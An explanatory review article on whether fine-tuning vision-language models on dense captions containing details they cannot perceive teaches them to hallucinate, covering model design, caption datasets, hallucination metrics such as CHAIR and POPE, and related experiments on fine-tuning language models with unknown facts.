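# Training vision-language models on descriptions richer than they can perceive

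## How vision-language models learn to describe images

A vision-language model is a language model that also receives an image. A component called a vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), which the language model uses to write text about the image, such as an answer to a question, a one-line caption, or a paragraph describing the whole scene. These descriptions can help people with poor sight, and developers use them in bulk to train other models, including image generators.

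Vision-language models often state things that the image does not support, such as a bench where there is none or three oysters where there are five. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. The models learn to describe images by imitating descriptions that people or stronger models wrote. Since 2023, many of these descriptions have grown from one sentence to long paragraphs, known as dense captions, that give objects, attributes, counts, positions and visible text. A dense caption can contain details that the model in training cannot make out. One explanation of hallucination is that imitating those details teaches the model to state things it does not see. Rival explanations are errors in the captions, training that discourages the model from ending its description, and failure to use visual information that the model does have.

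### From image to text

The models in this dispute mostly share a design that Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe in outline: a vision encoder, a language model, and a connector between the two. LLaVA, an open model on which much later research builds, is a simple case. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took its encoder from CLIP, a system trained to match images with text, and its language model from Vicuna, an open chatbot. For an image $X_v$ the encoder $g$ produces a grid of vectors, $Z_v = g(X_v)$. The connector is a single matrix $W$ that converts each of these to the size of the language model's own word vectors:

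$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

The language model then processes the converted vectors, called image tokens, together with the words of the user's request. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a word or a piece of one.) Other designs condense the picture further. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) explains that in the BLIP family of models, a small network called a Q-Former draws information from the encoder's output into its own trainable tokens, and the language model receives only those.

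Images lose detail before they reach the language model because the encoder accepts only one fixed size. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, used versions of LLaVA with inputs of 256 × 256 and 336 × 336 pixels. The encoder divides the image into 14 × 14 pixel squares and outputs one vector for each, so the larger input yields 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. Phone photographs are much larger than these inputs. The photographs that Onoe, Rane and colleagues (2024) collected for *DOCCI* typically measure 2048 × 1536 pixels. Shrinking the long side to 336 pixels divides every length by about six, so each vector represents a block of roughly 85 × 85 pixels in the original. Lettering 30 pixels high shrinks to about 5 pixels. Three distant cars parked side by side may fall within one or two squares, making them hard for the language model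 to count.

This arithmetic gives only a rough idea of what a particular model will miss. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a street scene in which a model whose early training used only low-resolution images may miss the drawing on a van or the name of a hotel in the background. The paper adds that resolution is one of several visual weaknesses. A model with a larger input will fail on different details, so the limit has to be found separately for each model.

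### Learning by imitation

Developers usually start with an encoder and a language model that have already been trained separately, and teach them to work together. Liu, Li and colleagues first trained the connector alone on 595,000 pairs of images and short captions. They then trained both the connector and the language model on 158,000 longer examples, using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers word by word. They kept the encoder frozen throughout, so this training could not restore details that the encoder had failed to record.

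Fine-tuning lowers a quantity called the loss. For a reference answer made up of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\left(x_i \mid X_v,\, X_{\text{instruct}},\, x_{<i}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights, $X_{\text{instruct}}$ for the request, and $x_{<i}$ for the part of the reference answer that comes before token $i$. At each position the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens, and the loss depends on how much it gave to the one in the reference. If the next word is "red" and the model gave "red" a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0. Training then shifts the weights so that "red" becomes more likely in that position, given that image and those preceding words.

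The reference answers also include an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which teaches the model how long a description should be. The formula counts every word in the same way, whether or not it is accurate and whether or not the picture shows what it describes. This kind of training is also called behaviour cloning, because the model copies what a demonstrator did without access to what the demonstrator knew.

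### Where the detailed text comes from

Short captions were plentiful before 2023, but they don't teach a model to write a paragraph. COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, has about five human-written captions per photo, each around 11 words long. Images on the web come with alt text, a line of text the page attaches to a picture, but Garg, Burns and colleagues (2024) point out in *ImageInWords* that it may name only the place or the camera.

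Liu, Li and colleagues filled the gap with text written by GPT-4. The version they used accepted only text, so for each COCO photo they gave it the human captions and a list of objects with the coordinates of a box around each. From these, GPT-4 wrote 58,000 conversations, 77,000 answers to reasoning questions and 23,000 detailed descriptions. The whole set is called LLaVA-Instruct, and the descriptions alone are called Detail23K. In one example, which shows a black SUV in an underground car park, GPT-4's description places one person near the left of the vehicle, another in the middle and a third on the right, all working together to pack for a trip. The positions could come from the boxes and the trip comes from a caption, but GPT-4 inferred that all three are helping.

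Once models could take images as input, they were the obvious choice for writing captions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ShareGPT4V*, criticised the LLaVA method for making GPT-4 "imagine" the picture, and had GPT-4 Vision describe about 100,000 images directly. They prompted it to include more than appearance, such as a landmark's name and location. They then trained a smaller model on these captions and used it to write 1.2 million more, so most of the captions in ShareGPT4V come from a model trained to imitate GPT-4 Vision.

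In *From Pixels to Prose*, Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024) used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision to caption over 16 million web images for the PixelProse dataset. In one prompt, they asked the model to describe every object with its count, position and attributes, and to put any text in quotation marks. Some prompts also included the image's alt text, so that the model could write "Taj Mahal" instead of "White Marble Mausoleum". Of 100 captions they checked for text in the image, 76 gave it correctly, 4 got it wrong and 20 left it out.

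Access to the image does not prevent errors, even in much newer captioners. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people correct long captions written by Gemini-3-Pro. These reviewers found at least one error in 26% of the captions for nature photographs and 90% of those for film posters. The researchers had chosen images likely to cause errors, so the rates for ordinary pictures may be lower.

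Dense captions written by people are scarcer and take longer to produce. One of DOCCI's creators and his family took its photographs, arranging many of them to test counting, spatial relations or the reading of text. Many of the photos are nearly identical, and annotators had to write descriptions precise enough to tell them apart. As a result, 55% of the descriptions contain a count and 23% quote visible text, and both counting and reading get harder when an encoder shrinks the picture. For ImageInWords, Garg and colleagues started with a model's drafts, which crowd workers corrected and extended in turn. The guidelines told workers to include only what they could deduce from visual cues and to prefer precision when in doubt. PixMo, which Deitke and colleagues released in 2024, also relies on human annotators.

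| Set | Who or what looked at the image | Who or what wrote the text | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | People | The same people | 11 words |
| Detail23K | People, who supplied captions and boxes | Text-only GPT-4 | 609 characters |
| ShareGPT4V, first 100,000 | GPT-4 Vision | GPT-4 Vision | 942 characters |
| ShareGPT4V, further 1.2 million | A smaller captioning model | The same model | 826 characters |
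| PixelProse | Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 106 words |
| DOCCI | People | The same people | 136 words |
| ImageInWords | A model, then people | People, from the model's drafts | 217 tokens |

The datasets' creators measured length in different units. Assuming about five characters per word, Detail23K descriptions are about 120 words long and the first ShareGPT4V captions are nearly 190.

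### How researchers score a description

CHAIR, the oldest of the measures in common use here, counts objects. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it at two levels:

$$\text{CHAIR}_{\text{object}} = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentioned objects}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_{\text{caption}} = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

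Lower scores are better. A program searches the caption for the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels, using a list of synonyms ("player" counts as "person"), and compares what it finds with the photo's object labels and human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues give the example "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The program finds a person, a phone and a bench, but the photo has no bench, so the object-level score is 1/3. The caption-level score is 1 because the caption mentions at least one absent object.

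CHAIR is still a standard measure. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes a typical set-up, with 500 COCO photos and captions of up to 512 tokens, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same two ratios and token limit. But CHAIR scores depend heavily on caption length. When Li and colleagues asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", LLaVA's average output grew from 64 to 91 words and its caption-level score rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. The model can name an absent object in each sentence it adds, so a training method can improve the score just by making the model write less. CHAIR also doesn't measure errors in colours, counts, positions or lettering. It could therefore miss much of the harm, if there is any, from training on details too fine for the model to perceive.

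Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a steadier test. It asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and half of them concern absent objects. These are drawn at random, from the most common objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photo ("adversarial"). The version in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) asks six questions about each of 500 images per setting in each of three datasets, for a total of 27,000 questions. In the random setting, the first LLaVA answered yes 95% of the time and was right on 54% of the questions, barely better than chance. POPE avoids the length problem, but a model's answers to direct questions about objects may differ from what it writes in a paragraph. Lee and colleagues found that POPE scores did not reliably predict the accuracy of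 long captions.

MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open questions of eight types, including attributes, counting, spatial relations and full descriptions. They chose questions on which one version of LLaVA hallucinated. A text-only GPT-4 compares each response with a human answer and a list of the image's contents, then rates it from 0 to 6, where 3 or more means no hallucination. In a check on two models, GPT-4 agreed with human judges in 94% of cases on whether a response contained a hallucination. An uninformative answer without errors gets a 3 and a very informative one with an error gets a 2, so evasive models can do well, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

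Factuality and coverage are the most useful pair of measures for dense captions. Factuality is the share of a caption's statements that are true of the image, and coverage is the share of the image's recorded content that the caption conveys. To measure factuality, Lee and colleagues have GPT-4o split the caption into individual statements and judge each against the image and a human caption. For coverage, they prepared about 50 multiple-choice questions per image, which a language model answers from the caption alone.

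The caption for the photo of the woman on the phone makes three statements: there is a woman, she is talking on a cell phone, and she is sitting on a bench. Only the bench is wrong, so factuality is 2/3, or 67%. If there are ten questions about the photo and the caption contains the right answers to two of them, who is in the picture and what she is doing, coverage is 20%. Deleting the bench raises factuality to 100% and leaves coverage at 20%. Adding a correct remark about her coat could raise coverage, while a wrong one would lower factuality.

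Results from real models show why factuality and coverage should be considered together. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Idefics2, an open model that tends to answer briefly, scored 85% for factuality but only 13% for coverage, while GPT-4V scored 79% and 53%. The absolute numbers should be treated with caution, since careful human captions scored only 63% for factuality, which Lee and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's limits in reading images. When they deliberately falsified attributes in those captions, the score fell by just two points. Yanuka and colleagues measure much the same pair under the names precision and recall, but their automatic version checks statements against a human description of the photo, so a true statement that the description omits earns no credit.

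### Unseen details and false details

A training caption can go beyond what a model perceives in two ways, and the distinction between them is central to the dispute over hallucination. One is the unseen detail, a true statement that the model in training cannot reliably confirm from the image. Yanuka and colleagues describe a DOCCI photo of a monorail in Las Vegas, whose human description correctly mentions three limousines parked under the track. In their worked example, a small model was asked how many limousines there were and answered correctly in only 4 of 10 attempts.

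A false detail is wrong about the image no matter who looks at it. To test their measures, Lee and colleagues took an accurate description of a cat trying to catch a peacock feather and added a small red ball rolling nearby, which is not in the photo. Someone who could see both pictures clearly would remove the ball from this description but keep the limousines in the other.

Checking a caption against its image can reveal false details, but finding details that a model cannot perceive requires testing that particular model. Yanuka and colleagues compared three small models and found some questions that all three failed and others that only one failed. The perception gap, meaning the difference between what a caption states and what the model in training can make out, therefore depends on the model as well as the caption. The gap can also come from missing knowledge. A model may see a white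 marble building clearly but not recognise it as the Taj Mahal, even though that label is correct.

During training, the two kinds of detail can be hard to tell apart. The loss rewards the model for predicting "three limousines" and "a small red ball" in the same way, and the image gives little or no evidence for either. CHAIR and the other measures score only what the model writes after training, so a high error rate can't show which kind of caption caused it. Some datasets contain both kinds. Chen and colleagues note that the bounding boxes behind LLaVA-Instruct led GPT-4 to mention objects in obscure corners of the picture, which may be real but too small for LLaVA's encoder, while GPT-4's guesses about the rest of the scene could be wrong.

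## The argument that true captions can teach a model to guess

Some researchers hold that even an accurate caption, such as one with a correct count of three limousines, can teach a model to hallucinate. Their argument began with text-only language models. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, made it in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023. Berkeley News released the lecture as a podcast episode, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

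### Answers the model does not know

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman pictured a language model as having a knowledge graph, a network of facts absorbed from its training text. Fine-tuning teaches the model how to use that graph. If a fine-tuning example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "sci-fi", a model that already has this fact learns to answer from its graph. Another example might pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, *Solo*. A model without that fact has no way to get from the question to the answer, but it can still learn to respond to a question about a film with a title. Schulman concluded that correct answers teach a model to make things up when its graph lacks the facts.

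The people who write the answers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows. Having a stronger model write the answers doesn't help either. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more, because ChatGPT knows things they don't.

Goldberg (2023) spelled out the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describing two things that can happen when a model trains on an answer it doesn't know. It may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may generalise, as developers want it to, and learn to answer such questions whether or not it knows the answer. Goldberg noted that copying another model can also cause the opposite problem, because the student may learn to decline questions that it could have answered but its teacher could not.

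He restricted the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. When the user supplies a text and asks for a summary, the text contains everything the model needs, and Goldberg thought imitation worked very well. Describing an image looks like the same kind of task as summarizing a text, because the image is part of the input. Schulman's argument applies to captions only if the model fails to perceive some of the image.

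Sun and colleagues made that connection later in 2023, when they introduced LLaVA-RLHF, a version of LLaVA trained further with human feedback. They attributed hallucination partly to the poor quality of training data written by models such as GPT-4 and partly to behaviour cloning itself, citing Schulman for the second. They argued that labellers don't know what the model perceives in an image, so copying their answers trains the model to guess about content it is unsure of. They proposed reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, as a way to teach it to express uncertainty. They made this argument in their discussion of limitations, and none of their experiments separates the effect of behaviour cloning from that of poor data.

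### Why the best imitator guesses

The training loss leads to the same conclusion without any appeal to a knowledge graph. Write $s$ for the scene as the captioner saw it and $z$ for the visual information that reaches the language model in a form it can use. Many different scenes can produce the same $z$. Take all the training captions that share the same $z$ and the same preceding words $c$, and let $q(x \mid z, c)$ be the share of them in which the next word is $x$. The model's average loss on that word is

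$$-\sum_x q(x \mid z,c)\,\log p_\theta(x \mid z,c) \;=\; H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

The first term on the right, the entropy of $q$, reflects how much the captions differ among themselves, and adjusting the model's weights can't change it. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual shares, and it reaches zero only when the two match. The loss is therefore lowest when

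$$p_\theta(x \mid z,c) \;=\; q(x \mid z,c) \;=\; \sum_s P(s \mid z,c)\; q(x \mid s,c)$$

The model does best by averaging what captioners would write about every scene that could have produced $z$, giving more weight to more common scenes. If captioners would use the same word for all of those scenes, the model gives that word nearly all the probability and is right. If they would use different words, the model spreads its probability among those words and then has to write one of them.

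Leo Gao described the consequence in an earlier essay, *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*. Drawing a word from this average has the same effect as inventing the missing part of the scene and then describing it as if the model had seen it. Gao stressed that nothing in the output marks the invented part.

Robotics researchers had met the same problem. A person steering a robot may go round an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss, and the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that the robot then learns to make the detour even when nothing is in the way. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017) analyses a learner that copies a better-informed planner. The learner in effect copies a "hallucinating oracle", which averages over the states of the world that the learner's observations allow. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy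 Ensembles* (2020) uses a sum almost identical to the one above to describe the best an imitator could do with infinite data, so more captions of the same kind would not remove the guessing.

Suppose that every caption in a training set gives the exact number of parked vehicles, and that the set includes a group of images the model cannot tell apart. The true count in this group is two in 30% of images, three in 45% and four in 25%. A well-trained model gives "two", "three" and "four" those same probabilities. If it always writes the most likely word, it writes "three" every time and is wrong in 55% of cases. If it samples a word from these probabilities, as chatbots often do, it is right with probability $0.30^2 + 0.45^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.355$ and wrong 64.5% of the time.

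"Several vehicles", taken loosely to mean more than one, would be true of every image in the group. But no caption in the set contains it, so any probability the model gives to "several" raises the loss. The average loss on the number word is 1.07 with the ideal probabilities. It would rise to 1.29 if the model moved a fifth of its probability to "several", and training would push the model back towards the numbers.

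The model's probabilities are accurate in one sense, because it gives "three" a 45% chance and "three" is right 45% of the time. But the caption doesn't show these probabilities, so a reader sees "three vehicles" whether the model could make out the count or guessed it. The model then uses the guess to predict the next words. In training, captions that said "three vehicles" described scenes with three vehicles, so the model may go on to give each of them a colour.

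Captions that hedge occasionally don't solve the problem. People write "several" when they can't count the vehicles, perhaps because a tree is in the way. A model that copies them learns to hedge as often as they do and on the images that are hard for them. If people hedge on one image in ten, and nothing in $z$ separates those images from the rest, the model gives a number nine times in ten, although it can't count the vehicles in any of the images.

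Gao adds that an imitator with all the demonstrator's information can still end up guessing if it is worse at working things out. For example, an agent that is bad at mental arithmetic will copy a person who is good at it and use the calculator too rarely. The same could happen with images. An encoder may record enough to count three cars, but if the language model fails to extract the number, the loss is the same as if it had never received that information. A caption can therefore describe more than a model perceives either because the encoder is weak or because the language model makes poor use of a good one.

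### Caption detail and image resolution

In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) reached a similar explanation through experiments on one kind of hallucination, naming objects that are not in the image. They had LLaVA and related models describe 100 images in detail. GPT-4 then picked out the objects in each description and matched them to a list of the objects in the image. The researchers used these matches to calculate the two CHAIR scores and a coverage score based only on objects.

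A larger language model made little difference. Going from 7 billion to 33 billion parameters lowered LLaVA's object-level score from 25.3% to 21.8% and left its caption-level score at 82%. More training data worsened the object-level score, which rose from 19.7% with 80,000 examples to 25.3% with 158,000. Zhai and colleagues therefore inspected the data. They attributed the problem to objects that COCO's annotators had labelled but that even people find hard to see, such as passengers behind a train window or a person with only their knees in view. They concluded that GPT-4 had not added absent objects when it wrote the LLaVA descriptions. They show three photographs and give no count, so this is weak evidence about how often GPT-4 went wrong across the whole set.

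If poor vision is what limits the model, sharper images should help. Zhai and colleagues compared versions of a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA at three input resolutions. They simulated the lowest by shrinking each image to 112 pixels and enlarging it again.

| Input size (pixels) | Object-level CHAIR | Caption-level CHAIR | Coverage | Objects named per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 21.7% | 79% | 32.0% | 9.1 |
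| 224 × 224 | 19.3% | 74% | 32.8% | 9.2 |
| 336 × 336 | 16.0% | 64% | 33.4% | 8.9 |

Hallucination fell as resolution rose, while the number of objects named hardly changed. This fits the perception-gap argument but can't establish it. Higher resolution narrows the gap between the captions and what the model can see, but it also lets the model see more during the test, so even a model that had never learned to guess should make fewer mistakes. A cleaner experiment would keep the model's vision the same and change only the captions.

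Zhai and colleagues distinguished contextual knowledge, the objects that the encoder can find in the image, from parametric knowledge, the associations between words stored in the model's weights. They argued that when a training caption names an object the encoder can't find, the model learns to predict that word from the other words around it. The model later names the object wherever those other words appear.

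To sort objects into the two groups, they ran a separate image-tagging model called RAM on the COCO photos. They counted an object as seen if RAM detected it and as inferred if RAM missed it. They then prepared one set of 10,000 captions, in which GPT-4 wrote new detailed descriptions using only the objects RAM had detected. The other set was LLaVA's 23,000 original detailed descriptions, with square brackets around the objects RAM had missed.

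They first fine-tuned LLaVA on the bracketed captions alone. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to bracket objects in its own descriptions, marking between one and two in each. Of the marked objects, 64% were absent from the image, compared with 17% of the unmarked ones. So once the training captions showed it how, the model could distinguish its guesses from its observations to a useful extent.

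The paper's headline figure, a 44% reduction in hallucination, comes from this experiment and depends on how bracketed objects are counted. It compares the original model's object-level score of 25.3% with a score of 14.0% that doesn't count bracketed objects as hallucinations. Counting them would raise the second score to about 26%, based on the averages in the paper. The model still named about as many absent objects as before, but it bracketed nearly half of them.

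The second experiment gave the model a dial. Zhai and colleagues froze LLaVA and added one trainable matrix $W$ just before the layer that chooses the next word. If $e$ is the vector that arrives at that point, the altered model uses

$$e' = e + \varepsilon\, W e$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to −1 while training on the captions limited to detected objects and to +1 while training on the original descriptions. A user can choose any value in between. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they removed the brackets from the original descriptions, which makes its results easier to interpret. The object-level score was 26.6% at +1 and 20.9% at −1, compared with 25.3% for ordinary LLaVA. Coverage stayed at about 33%. The descriptions at −1 were longer (134 words instead of 109), so the model didn't improve by writing less, but it did name fewer objects (8.0 instead of 9.7).

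The 13-billion-parameter model improved much more, from 14.6% at +1 to 6.4% at −1. Almost all of the change came between −0.5, where it still scored 13.8%, and −1. Its training data also kept the brackets, so objects that it flagged may account for part of the low score.

These results are the best early support for the argument, because the captions at −1 differ from LLaVA's originals mainly in leaving out objects that are hard to see. But RAM stood in for LLaVA's own vision, and it may miss different objects than LLaVA does. Zhai and colleagues also didn't test captions with the same number of objects removed at random, so their experiment can't show whether it matters which objects are removed.

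### Copying GPT-4V

If Schulman was right about small models that copy ChatGPT, a small vision-language model that copies GPT-4V should have the same problem. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a side experiment. For the main experiment, the researchers collected responses to about 1,400 prompts from an open model called Muffin. People corrected the wrong passages, and the researchers trained Muffin to prefer the corrected versions. In a human evaluation on 146 prompts, the share of responses with at least one hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%.

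They then fine-tuned this improved model on 1,200 long image descriptions written by GPT-4V, which by their estimate received images at 7.6 times the model's resolution. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects. The share of responses with a hallucination rose to 75.3%, slightly above where Muffin had started, and the share with a wrong object rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. Errors of position and number also increased, but by less. Yu and colleagues cited Schulman's hypothesis and concluded that a stronger teacher is not always better, because the teacher's answers should match the student's abilities.

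The increase is large for so few examples, but much of it could come from the model mentioning more objects. If each mention carried the same independent risk of error as before, making 1.8 times as many mentions would raise the share of responses with an error from 55.5% to about 77%, close to the 75.3% that Yu and colleagues measured. For wrong objects alone, the same calculation gives 36%, well below the measured 45.2%, so in this category the model seems to have become less reliable per mention too.

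GPT-4V's captions were also not entirely true. In the same human evaluation, 45.9% of its responses contained a hallucination. The student could have been copying false details as well as details it couldn't see, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### What would count for or against the argument

If the perception-gap argument is right, captions can do harm even when every word in them is true. Suppose researchers trained one model on dense captions that people had thoroughly checked, and another on the same captions without the details the model can't perceive. The first model should hallucinate more, whereas if false details were the whole problem, the checked captions would be safe. Neither HallE-Control nor the GPT-4V experiment provides this test, because nobody had fully verified the captions in either.

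Since the perception gap differs from model to model, the harm should differ too. Deleting the details that a particular model misses should therefore help that model more than deleting the same number at random, or deleting details that another model misses. Yanuka and colleagues came close to this test by editing captions to fit individual models.

Hedging should also help, provided that the hedges cover details the model can't see. Changing "three limousines" to "several limousines" keeps the caption the same length and still mentions the cars. If this change alone improved the model, the improvement would be hard to explain by the rival view that detailed captions do harm by discouraging the model from stopping. Zhai and colleagues came closest to testing this with their bracketed captions, which led the model to flag its guesses but not to make fewer of them.

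If the argument is right, the model's errors should be plausible, such as three cars where there are four, and should cluster in details that captions usually give but the model can't make out. Frequent errors about large objects in plain view probably have another cause, because the ideal imitator in the derivation guesses only where $z$ doesn't determine the word.

The derivation shows that a model trained on captions with counts it can't perceive will guess counts on similar images when someone asks for a similar caption. It doesn't establish Schulman's broader claim that this kind of training teaches a general habit of answering without knowing. A model might instead learn something narrow, such as that long captions contain numbers. It could then guess in a long caption but still admit, when a user asks directly, that it can't tell how many cars there are. The mathematics also doesn't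 imply that a model that guesses at distant cars will add a bench to an empty pavement it sees clearly. The model might also memorise many of its training captions, which Goldberg regarded as harmless.

Readers raised related objections in the comments on Goldberg's essay. One argued that fine-tuning all of a model's weights also updates its knowledge, so *Solo* would simply become a fact the model knows. This objection is weaker for images, because a model can reuse a film title it has learned, but learning the number of limousines in one photo doesn't help it count those in the next. Another reader cited OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In that paper, which Schulman co-wrote, the model trained by imitation hallucinated less than both the base model and the versions trained further with reinforcement learning. A third reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement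 learning held only for the largest model.

Researchers would need experiments to learn how far the habit of guessing spreads. Text is easier to start with, because they can test whether a language model knows a fact before they train it on that fact, as Gekhman and colleagues did in 2024.

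## What fine-tuning language models on unknown facts showed

### Sorting facts by what a model knows

Testing Schulman's argument on text requires a way to tell which facts a model already has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) devised one for short factual questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. Before any fine-tuning, they put each question to a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 in ten different prompts, each with four solved examples of the same kind. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 more sampled with some randomness, which gave 170 answers per question.

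A fact counts as HighlyKnown if the model's most likely answer is correct for all ten prompts, and as MaybeKnown if it is correct for only some of them. It is WeaklyKnown if only sampled answers are ever correct, and Unknown if all 170 answers are wrong. For example, when asked where Benedict is, the model gave answers including Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct one, Hubbard County. About a third of the questions were Unknown. The Unknown label seems reliable, because models fine-tuned on other facts answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

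### What happens as a model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions each and varied the share of Unknown facts from none to all. They trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model answered every training question correctly. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the new facts could not help. A model that scored lower than another had mostly failed on facts it knew before fine-tuning, and the researchers counted these failures as hallucinations.

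The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones. It then fell as the model learned the rest. With equal numbers of known and Unknown facts, test accuracy went from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs. A simple formula fits the results across all the mixtures:

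$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two numbers are how many known and Unknown training facts the model has learned so far. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. In the half-and-half mixture, it predicts that learning all the Unknown facts lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the drop the researchers measured. Learning Unknown facts also made the model worse at seven kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, learning the locations of obscure places made it worse at naming a company's founder. The coefficient for these questions was smaller, at −3.0.

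Stopping training at the peak avoided nearly all of this harm. Removing the Unknown facts from a training set barely changed the result at that point. After 50 epochs, removing them clearly helped, and it helped more when they made up a larger share of the set. Models trained only on known facts lost little from the extra epochs.

The researchers also trained on one category at a time. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on all test questions and on the HighlyKnown ones alone:

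| Training facts | All questions, at peak | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown, at peak | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 epochs on Unknown facts, the model failed on almost half of the questions it had once answered reliably. Training worked best on facts the model partly knew, labelled MaybeKnown. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) then fine-tuned two open models on MaybeKnown facts alone and sorted all the facts again by how well each model knew them. Qwen2-7B no longer reliably answered 21% of its HighlyKnown facts, so some forgetting occurs even without training on unknown facts. A second round of training on the facts that had become MaybeKnown, with some HighlyKnown ones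 mixed in, raised test accuracy only from 33.0% to 33.8%.

The same experiment shows that the sorting is imprecise. When the researchers repeated it on an unchanged model, 22% of the MaybeKnown facts and about 9% of the HighlyKnown facts landed in a different category, so chance explains part of the apparent forgetting. But no HighlyKnown facts fell below MaybeKnown on the retest, while 9% did after fine-tuning.

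Another remedy is to keep the Unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this in the half-and-half mixture, the model answered 58.7% of test questions at its peak and got 61.8% of those right. Further training did not change that accuracy. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) refines the method by grading how well the model knows each fact. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and the model became better at expressing uncertainty about unknown questions.

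The main experiments give a wrong guess and an admission of ignorance the same score, so a model that learned to guess in the first epoch would not score any lower for it. The finding that Unknown facts are harmless before the peak therefore covers only questions the model could have answered. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such scoring helps cause hallucination, since developers train and select models using tests that reward guessing.

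### Guesses copy the unfamiliar training examples

What a model writes when it does not know the answer is the subject of Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. An unfamiliar question gives the model too little to find the right answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

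$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, and $s_i$ is the answer attached to question $x_i$. Under the ordinary fine-tuning loss, the best blind guess is the distribution of answers in those examples. An ideal imitator of captions would learn the same distribution if the input contained no usable information about the answer.

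They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, producing one model from each set. In both sets, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but were half B and half C in the second. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, while the second model's approached half B and half C.

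In a trivia experiment, researchers changed the answers to unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know". The resulting model gave that response more often as test questions became less familiar, whereas a model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers. When the researchers instead attached the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often. The benefit therefore depends on attaching "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions.

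Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the reward discouraged guessing. A right answer earned 2 points, a wrong one −3 and abstaining 0, so guessing scored better than abstaining on average only if the guess had more than a 60% chance of being right. Models trained with this reward increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions. Models trained with a reward of −3 for abstaining as well guessed instead.

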